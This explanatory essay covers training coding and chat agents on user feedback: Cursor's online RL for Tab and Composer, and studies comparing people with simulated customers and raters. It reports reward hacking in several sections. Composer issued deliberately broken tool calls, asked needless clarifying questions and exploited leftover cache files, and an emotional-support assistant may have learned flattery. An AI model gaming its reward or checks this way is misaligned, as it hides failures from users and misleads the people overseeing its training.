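Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types or moves the cursor, over 400 million times a day. It predicts the user's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab should sometimes show nothing. GitHub's Copilot in 2022 used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions that are likely to be wrong.

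In their example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows only suggestions above that threshold. Cursor could set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

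Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion. The simple version would favour trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance would receive an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function with a 40% chance would receive 0.15, although the function saves far more typing.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, the change would look like this:

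| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Showing 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate leaves the number of accepted suggestions almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), whatever the starting rate. The improvement therefore came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Acceptance is a quick judgment, and a user can press Tab to accept a suggestion and then delete the code a minute later. Rejection can be ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user is still reading a long suggestion.

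### A new Composer every five hours

Composer carries out whole tasks, so no single key press records what the user thought of its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop, published in March 2026, that repeats these steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of Composer, collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of interaction.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
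3. Training adjusts all the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

One cycle takes about five hours. Users don't have to answer any questions, but they do try out each new version.

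Cursor hasn't published the formula for the reward, though part of it depends on Composer's edits. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses in A/B tests of the software around its models. The *Keep Rate* is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. The other measure uses a language model to look for signs of dissatisfaction in the user's next message, such as a pasted error report.

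A five-hour training cycle can reward an edit for surviving a few hours at most. If the user finds a bug the following week and deletes the code, Composer has already been rewarded for it.

### Why the data must be recent

Cursor wants the data to be *on-policy*, meaning it comes from the version of the model being trained. Training the Tab model, for example, requires on-policy data because the training method estimates how a small change in the model's behaviour would affect the average reward. This estimate is correct only if the recorded actions occur as often as the current model would choose them.

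Suppose an older version of the agent showed a certain kind of suggestion half the time, and the current version shows it a tenth of the time. The old records then contain it five times too often. If users usually reject it, an update based on those records lowers its probability five times too strongly, and may suppress it even where users would want it. Developers can correct for this by reweighting the old records, but large corrections make the estimate noisier.

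The Tab model's cycle takes one and a half to two hours. Composer's is longer, but still short enough that nearly all the data comes from the current version. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy even then, and that training needs large batches of data to make progress.

### The A/B test

Cursor reports these changes from A/B testing of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
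| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The report gives no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates, and doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 81.8%. Detecting this difference would take about 7,500 edits per version, according to the formula used for the socialbots. Detecting a relative fall of 3.13% in dissatisfied messages from a starting rate of 20% would take about 64,000 messages per version. Cursor probably has enough users for both, so chance is not the main concern.

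A bigger problem is that the first two measures resemble the reward, as thumbs ratings did in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o, so a rise in the share of edits that persist is weak evidence that the code improved. The shorter wait may also have pleased users regardless of the code. An agent can also raise the share of its edits that persist by attempting only easy ones, and Cursor doesn't report how many edits each version made or how many tasks it finished.

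### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned to avoid difficult work in two ways. The first involved *tool calls*, the fixed-format requests it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the negative reward for failing.

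Genuine attempts at hard tasks usually failed, so training made them less likely and made broken tool calls, which were not penalised, more likely by comparison. This could look like progress. Suppose Composer succeeds at 90% of 80 easy tasks and 20% of 20 hard ones, or 76 of 100. If it then issues a broken call on every hard task, the data contain only the 80 easy tasks, and its recorded success rate rises from 76% to 90% even though it now completes only 72 tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples.

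Composer also gamed the reward by asking the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor didn't want to eliminate these questions, because they are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured fewer edits however rare edits became. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through its monitoring and changed the reward, after which the editing rate stabilised.

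Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward function but don't explain the quirk. A reward that compared each edit with the average edit, and gave questions a zero, would have this effect. Suppose Composer makes four equally common kinds of edit, which persist 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average is 75%, so the first two kinds score below zero and Composer learns to ask questions instead. The average then rises to 85%, so the 80% edits also score below zero, and eventually only the safest kind is left. The Tab model's example reward avoids this because its threshold stays at 25% regardless of how good the other suggestions are.

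### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that cheating is harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and are "less forgiving", so each hack serves as a bug report that Cursor can use to improve the training.

The agent's needless questions only partly support this argument. Real users were present throughout, but the reward encouraged the questions until Cursor's staff noticed that the editing rate was falling and intervened. Users' annoyance can correct a model only if the reward includes it or someone at the company looks for it.

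Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor found both tricks through automated monitoring, without relying on user complaints.

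User feedback is least useful when users can't see the fault. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to their project. *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production* includes these figures in a sponsored note, and Sonar has an interest in the result. The figures still make it doubtful that users have checked the edits they keep.

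Suppose two versions of an agent each make 100 edits, and users keep everything except the faults they notice:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | 80 | 75 |
| Faulty edits, noticed and removed | 12 | 5 |
| Faulty edits, unnoticed and kept | 8 | 20 |
| Edits that persist | 88 | 95 |

The new version writes worse code but has a higher Keep Rate because its mistakes are harder to see. Callers to the Cambridge telephone systems similarly overlooked more failures when the system behaved sensibly. Cursor's argument holds for faults that users notice soon enough to affect the reward. For other faults, Cursor would need an independent check, such as having programmers review a random sample of the edits users kept.

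### Feedback on longer tasks

When Cursor described the loop, most interactions were short, and Composer received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to work for longer between user messages, and feedback to become less frequent but clearer because users would judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. They said they were adapting the loop for this.

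A finished result may be easier to judge if the user can try it out, but a long task also produces more code than anyone is likely to read. Cursor quotes an engineer on the software project Rspack who could leave the agent alone for 52 hours and come back to 151,000 lines of code. Reading them at one line every two seconds would take 84 hours. This much code could persist largely because nobody has looked at it.

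Long tasks also make credit assignment harder, because one bad tool call among hundreds would hardly affect the final reward. To correct such mistakes directly, Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, partly with hints inserted where the model had gone wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint lists the available tools. For that turn only, Cursor trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with users' follow-up messages.

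Cursor also trained later models on users' behaviour, though not necessarily by using it as a reward. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, reports training on trillions of tokens that included developers' interactions with agents. It describes reinforcement learning on difficult problems built for the purpose, each with a way to check the solution. Cursor says reinforcement learning for the later Grok 4.7 gave more weight to problems that take many hours. In its announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5, Cursor doesn't say whether the five-hour loop was still in use, or report any results from user feedback on longer tasks.

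## Replacing the simulated users of τ-bench with people

Cursor trains its agent on live use partly because people are hard to simulate. In 2026, two research teams measured what goes wrong when a language model plays the customer. Both replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with people. One team also asked these people whether the agent had completed the task, so their answers can be compared with the test's own rule for success.

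### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has to follow a company policy and uses tools to read and change a database of customers and orders. The simulated customer is a language model with a written instruction that the agent can't see. Unlike the early Cambridge simulator, the simulated customer writes its own sentences.

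In one task, the instruction describes Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle, and also to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. A successful conversation could go like this:

1. The simulated customer makes both requests, and the agent finds the order.
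2. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent explains that she has to choose.
3. The agent looks up the prices and reports that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. The customer chooses the return and confirms it.
5. The agent records the return, with the order number, the bottle's item number and the customer's credit card.
6. The customer sends a stop signal, and a program calculates the reward.

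The reward is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise each is 0. An agent that rounds the savings to $54 and $42 earns nothing, even if it returns the bottle correctly. An agent that records the return without asking for confirmation breaks the shop's policy but can still earn 1. For this reason, Yao and colleagues accept that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but not sufficient.

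The check is fast and needs no judge, but it works only if each instruction has exactly one correct outcome, so Mei Davis's instruction specifies which option she prefers. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities and rewrote instructions that could lead to different results.

Repeating each task revealed how inconsistent agents were. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was about 25%. Repeating tasks this often would be impractical with people.

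### 451 people play the customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), by Zhou and colleagues, reports the larger of the two studies. The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Three groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations with GPT-5.2 as the agent. GPT-5.2 then attempted the same tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer.

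People wrote very differently from GPT-4o, one of these models:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty, as in "maybe" or "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and asked again. When it later asked about the order, the person wasn't sure which one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added without being asked that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns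 and GPT-4o three.

In an airline task, the reservation on the screen was for the wrong trip. The person answered "No" and then typed "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right reservation, and told the agent to add three bags to the other one. Zhou and colleagues present these replies as reactions to the agent's mistake, although the person had supplied the first wrong reservation number.

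The users GPT-4o simulated could also be too dramatic. A person who wanted to exchange a luggage set for a red one asked, "Is that even possible?" In the same task, GPT-4o's simulated user wondered whether they were "cursed with bad luck" and said they were crossing their fingers.

The researchers combined such measures into an index from 0 to 100. For each measure, the similarity between a model's value M and the human value H is

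100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 (100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3)), and its share of very short messages scores 7. The index averages four groups of these scores with two others, one for how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matched its rate with people, and one for how closely the model's ratings matched people's. The three groups of participants scored 92.9 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models did not reliably score higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Since style counts for as much as the success rate, a simulator could score well on the index and still give a misleading estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

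### Higher success and warmer ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%. With 495 human conversations, chance can account for only about 4 points of that 14-point gap. The four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people all produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions.

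The researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by supplying information early and cooperating when the agent goes wrong. This is plausible, but participants' own mistakes would also lower the success rate. If someone playing Mei Davis forgets to ask about the exchange, the agent may never mention the $41.64, in which case it earns no reward, however well it behaves. So the gap reflects both harder conversations and less careful reading of the instructions.

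GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations, using the same survey as the participants. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed averaged 1.11 points higher than theirs, more than half the range of the three-point scale. Its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, but those for whether the agent had completed the task were 0.15 points lower. The model's ratings were thus higher mainly for how the conversation felt, which a rule can't check.

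Simulated customers don't always give more generous ratings than real ones. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a "digital twin" of each person from a detailed survey and gave it the same shopping tasks. The twins rated their satisfaction more cautiously than the people did. They usually matched their person's decision on whether to buy something, but only about 2% chose the same product. A company can't correct simulated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the error depends on the simulator and the task.

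### When the reward and the customer disagree

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task. They could choose from five answers:

- no, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained
- no, the task failed
- partially
- yes
- fully, beyond expectations

People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

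The second figure counts partial success as falling short. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether it also includes the explained refusals, but they cite it as evidence that the reward misses policy failures, which suggests that the figure includes them. They also report that 81% of the explained refusals received a reward of 1.

These percentages and the success rate are enough to estimate how often the reward and the customer agreed. At 63.6%, about 315 of the 495 conversations had a reward of 1, and 180 had a reward of 0. If the 33% includes refusals, and partial success counts as falling short in both groups, the following counts fit all the published figures:

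| Customer's answer | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, or beyond expectations | 211 | 127 |
| No, because of a policy the agent explained | 60 | 14 |
| Failed or only partly completed | 44 | 39 |
| Total | 315 | 180 |

If only the first row counts as success for the customer, the two measures agree in 211 + 14 + 39 = 264 conversations, or 53%. Chance would give 55%, since roughly two-thirds of the conversations are successful by each measure. Giving every conversation a reward of 1 would match the customers' judgments 68% of the time.

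Refusals make the disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's policy. The agent refuses, explains why, and correctly leaves the database unchanged. The customer answers no and the reward is 1, but the answer and the reward don't really conflict. If explained refusals count as good outcomes, agreement rises to 310 conversations, or 63%, compared with 59% by chance (κ = 0.09). The share of rewarded conversations that customers considered failures or partial successes falls from 33% to 14%.

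That still leaves the 127 conversations in which the customer was satisfied but the agent received a reward of 0. The reward also predicted other opinions poorly, since ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance had nearly the same distribution whether it was 0 or 1.

### Who was wrong about the outcome

One defence of the reward is that customers can be mistaken. They never see the database, so if the agent sends Mei Davis's refund to the wrong card, the person playing her may leave satisfied even though the reward is correctly 0. A real customer might notice the error only when the money failed to arrive. Callers to the Cambridge telephone systems also reported successes that hadn't happened.

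But the reward can also be 0 because the participant departed from the instruction. Suppose the person playing Mei Davis picks the exchange instead of the return. The agent carries it out correctly and the person is satisfied, but the database doesn't match the expected outcome. This mismatch wouldn't arise with a real customer, who has no instruction to misread.

The second study gives some idea of how common this is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 conversations with people that had earned a reward of 0, and another 45 with simulated customers, and decided who had caused each failure:

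| Source of the failure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 28 | 18 |
| Agent | 11 | 22 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 4 |

When people played the users, the agent was at least partly responsible for only 16 of the 45 failures. If the same proportion held for Zhou and colleagues' 180 unrewarded conversations, the agent was at least partly at fault in about 64 of them. This is a rough guess, because Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and a different selection of tasks. Still, it suggests that many of the satisfied customers were right to be satisfied with the agent, and that the reward penalised the agent for the customers' mistakes.

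The defence also concerns only what happened to the order. Even where the reward is right about the database, it fails as a proxy for user satisfaction, and it fails the conversation-level test badly here. Zhou and colleagues can't determine whether it would rank several agents in the order that people prefer, because people talked only to GPT-5.2.

Another objection is that participants were acting, so they did not lose money if a refund went astray or have to keep the wrong chair. People with no stake in the outcome may be less likely to check it and more willing to accept a refusal, which would make their ratings too high. But real customers might be more pleased to get a refund than participants pretending to want one, which would make the participants' ratings too low. Only a study of customers with their own orders could show which effect is larger.

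The researchers also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants played the role badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. This filter may have removed some confused or uncooperative people who were behaving naturally, in which case the true difference between people and simulators is larger than the study found.

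### Calibration across difficulty, dialect and age

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the agent's success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 shop tasks with each of four models as the customer. The average was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could therefore report an improvement of almost 9 points after changing only the simulated customer.

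To compare simulated users with people, the researchers grouped tasks by how many times the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They chose three tasks from each of the six groups, from no successes to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants could write as they normally would.

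The researchers then calculated a *calibration error*, which measures how far simulated results are from human ones at each level of difficulty:

ECE = Σ wᵢ·|hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. ECE stands for expected calibration error. The absolute value keeps overestimates and underestimates from canceling out.

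For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. At the fourth level, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people. If each level had a sixth of the conversations, these two levels contributed (30.8 + 21.0)/6 = 8.6 of the 15.1 points. The overall success rates were 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with people, so comparing only those would have missed most of the error.

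Part of the error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They used the same five simulated runs to sort tasks into levels and to measure the agent's success rate. If the agent completes a task with simulated customers 20% of the time, it still has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks at the 0% level were probably ones the agent could sometimes complete. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have seemed too pessimistic about the hardest tasks and too optimistic about the easiest. This explains less of the gap at the fourth level, which isn't at either end. A small error is also normal. Zhou and colleagues found a difference of about 7 points when they used a similar measure to compare their groups of participants with one another.

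Most of Zhou and colleagues' simulators made the agent look too successful overall, while GPT-4o in Seshadri and colleagues' study understated success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderate ones. The choice of tasks may account for this difference. Seshadri and colleagues gave every difficulty level equal weight, so half their tasks were ones the simulator rarely or only sometimes completed. GPT-4o averaged 68% on the full set of shop tasks, so easier tasks must be more common there. For participants aged 18 to 34, simulated customers consistently overstated success on easy tasks. These overestimates would count for more in the full set, probably bringing the overall result closer to Zhou and colleagues'. The two studies also used different agents.

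The largest differences between groups were within the United States. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American English (SAE), and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular English (AAVE):

| Age | Success, SAE | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
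| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The gap in success grows from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest. The overall difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Most groups had about 40 people, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22, so its 33.4% could easily be off by 10 points.

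Testing the agent only with GPT-4o as the simulated user would give a success rate of 50% on these tasks, which is almost exactly right for the SAE speakers but 11 points too high for the AAVE speakers. The agent performed the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for AAVE speakers and 25.2% for SAE speakers. The study can't show that dialect itself caused these differences, because race and dialect coincided in every participant. The researchers also relied on people's descriptions of their own English and didn't measure how much AAVE they used in the chat.

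In India, Kenya and Nigeria, where all participants were under 35, the agent succeeded in 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7% of tasks. These rates didn't differ significantly from one another or from those of young Americans. The simulator's errors were still larger for these three groups, at 18.9, 15.6 and 17.6 points, than for young SAE speakers.

Seshadri and colleagues tried two simple corrections to the simulator. Telling it to be less polite reduced the error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points and for Indian participants by 6.2, but raised it for SAE speakers by 2.4. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

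These changes may be mostly noise. With the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which the researchers take as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But if a task succeeds half the time, two sets of five runs produce the same number of successes only 25% of the time, so many tasks would have moved if the researchers had repeated the original runs.

### Realistic habits and invented biographies

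τ-bench covers only customer service, and its participants followed a script. In May 2026, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, published a comparison with people who had used chatbots for their own purposes. They selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS in which the user spent at least four turns on one task, in 16 areas such as health, travel and job applications. They summarised each task in a short description and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

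Some simulators received only the task. Others also received an invented persona to suit it, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. One simulator, UserLM, was a model that other researchers had trained on real users' messages. A language model then labelled what feedback users gave and what they revealed about themselves. In the table, a distance of 0 means that simulated and real users had the same mix of labels, and 100 means that the mixes had nothing in common:

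| User | Words per conversation | Distance, feedback | Distance, personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

The prompted models wrote far more than real users and gave much more positive feedback. Giving the models personas left their feedback almost unchanged but made them reveal even more about their supposed lives. Part of the difference in feedback may come from the assistants, because real users had talked to various models, some weaker than GPT-4o-mini, and may have had more to complain about.

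UserLM was closest to real users on most measures, though it had an advantage because its training data also came from WildChat. It did much worse on τ-bench, where it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Training on real messages taught it how people write to chatbots, but not how to play a particular customer with a list of requirements.

More detailed information about the user can help if it comes from a real person. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers got help with a maths problem or wrote a document with one of nine assistants. The workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o extracted a profile of each user from the conversation, including message length, grammar, how often they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. It then played that user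 and, in a separate step, rated the assistant.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each assistant at each difficulty level in tutoring and for each assistant on each type of document, which gave 27 averages per task. Profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human averages from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, while a human one cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for documents.

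These correlations show that simulators can help compare assistants, but they reveal little about individual users. People often disagreed about the same assistant. Of 34 pairs of workers who had the same maths problem and assistant, 19 gave ratings more than one point apart.

The kind of information in a profile seems to matter more than the amount. For tutoring, a profile of only how the student interacted worked better than one that also covered writing style and knowledge. Liu and colleagues' personas described who the user was supposed to be, and the models talked about it. Dou and colleagues' profiles instead described how a real user had behaved, including how little they wrote.

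Those profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the test was easier than predicting how a new user would react. A company needs real conversations before it can build such profiles, and its existing users may not resemble the customers of its next product. Dou and colleagues then used their profiles to compare 18 assistants, including GPT-5, but had collected human ratings for only nine assistants, all older.

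## Simulated users that rate the assistant

In τ-bench, the simulated customer only has to talk, because the reward comes from a rule-based check of the database at the end of the conversation. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. If a simulated user asks for a cover letter and then writes "make it less formal", the conversation can continue, but training has no reward to maximize, and the same message could follow a good draft or a poor one.

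Developers usually get the score from a *judge*, a separate language model that reads and rates the conversation. This adds a call to a second model, which has to be capable. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant with judges of two sizes. The assistant met 29% of the requirements in a test built from real users' requests before training, 35% after training with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and 41% after training with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

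A judge also sees the conversation as an outsider, and language models that graded other people's conversations agreed only weakly with the ratings those people gave. A chatbot can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes during training, even when it talks with a simulated user. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot talked to a simulated patient while a separate reward model scored each reply. The chatbot learned to ask too many questions and to phrase them as lists of options, as it had when it trained on single replies.

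### A simulated mood as the reward

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, uses simulated users to score an assistant on emotional support. Each simulated user has a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model playing the user writes down how the reply made the user feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and then answers. The reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100.

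Training raised a 7-billion-parameter assistant's average emotion score from 13.3 to 79.2. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the gain mainly shows that the assistant learned to get higher scores from DeepSeek-V3. The emotion score had earlier agreed well with psychological measures of empathy, but that was before anyone had trained an assistant to raise it. The assistant also came to praise users much more often during training. The praise may be good emotional support or flattery, and the score alone can't show which.

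Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter simulated user that revealed less and accepted fewer of the assistant's approaches. The assistant trained with this user scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test. Even when tested with the strict user, it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the assistant trained with the easier user. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak assistant too little positive feedback to learn from. Less cooperative simulated users may therefore be more realistic without being better for training.

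### A rating before every message

Naous and colleagues, at Google Research and Georgia Tech, wanted a simulator that behaved like real chatbot users and also rated the assistant. They built it in four steps:

1. They took WildChat's logs, removed toxic, non-English and repetitive conversations, and kept 135,901.
2. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, each conversation up to one of the user's later messages. Gemini inferred what the user had thought of the reply just before that message.
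3. Gemini recorded this as a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant had followed the instructions, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral), and a summary of any feedback in a few words.
4. They trained smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family to produce this private record and then the user's message. The simulator sees the conversation so far and a short description of what the user wants, but not the message it is about to write.

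In the researchers' example, the simulated user wants to build a browser extension:

| Assistant's reply | Private thought | Rating | Reaction | User's next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it has no access to interfaces | It misunderstood my setup | 2 | Critique | "try something different" |
| Offers another way to do it | The result has a formatting error | 1 | Critique | Pastes the error |
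| Explains the error | The instructions were useful | 5 | Neutral | Asks for a working example file |

The last message could come from a satisfied user or a frustrated one. The private rating removes the ambiguity, provided that it is right.

Gemini generated all 238,636 records, so none of these ratings came from WildChat users. It labelled 14.15% of the reactions as critique, 1.26% as praise and 84.59% as neutral. In the neutral cases, the user's message expressed no judgment, so the rating depends heavily on Gemini's own assessment of the reply.

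The last reply in each conversation has no record, so the simulator never learns how satisfied people were when they left. The researchers told Gemini to consider only faults that a user could realistically notice, such as the wrong format or a missing part. This makes the ratings more like a user's, but a wrong answer can get a 5 if it looks right.

### Agreement with Gemini and with people

Naous and colleagues tested the ratings in two ways. They first compared them with Gemini's labels for 9,484 replies that they had kept out of training. They then used Dou and colleagues' 909 tutoring and writing conversations, which the users had rated themselves. For these, the researchers averaged the simulator's ratings over the conversation. As a baseline, they used Gemma models that had no training on WildChat and simply followed an instruction to play the user. The table shows the correlations:

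| Simulator | Parameters | With Gemini's labels | With real users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Trained | 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Instructed | 12 billion | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Trained | 12 billion | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Instructed | 27 billion | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Trained | 27 billion | 0.45 | 0.38 |

When Gemini played the user, it rated replies without seeing the user's next message. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the labels it had written after seeing that message, so much of what the message reveals can't be predicted from the reply.

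The comparison with people's ratings matters more. Training significantly improved agreement with those ratings for the two smaller simulators but not for the largest, and larger trained simulators did no better than small ones. A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to about 16% of the variation in how people's ratings rank the conversations, and it matches the best predictions of Alexa Prize ratings. Because people rated whole conversations, the test can't show whether the simulator is right about a particular reply.

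The trained simulators also criticise replies less often than the real users they imitate. The smallest one criticised 55% of the replies that real users had criticised and about 3% of the others (calculated from the published precision and recall). If users criticise 14% of replies, as in the full data, this simulator would criticise about 10%. A version trained only to write messages, without private records, criticised slightly more of the replies that real users had criticised (59%).

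### Training an assistant on the ratings

The researchers then used the smallest simulators to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of 100,000 training tasks began with a real user's first message, and the assistant and simulator continued the conversation for up to three exchanges. The assistant attempted each task eight times so that GRPO could compare the attempts. The reward was the average rating over the conversation, given by either the simulator or a separate 14-billion-parameter judge.

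To test the result, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the assistant's answers to 1,024 WildBench tasks against a list of requirements for each one:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Computation (10¹⁹ operations) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 28.8% |
| Instructed | Judge | 5.26 | 39.8% |
| Instructed | Its own ratings | 2.10 | 40.5% |
| Trained on messages only | Judge | 5.29 | 40.6% |
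| Trained with private ratings | Judge | 5.48 | 41.1% |
| Trained with private ratings | Its own ratings | 2.45 | 41.4% |

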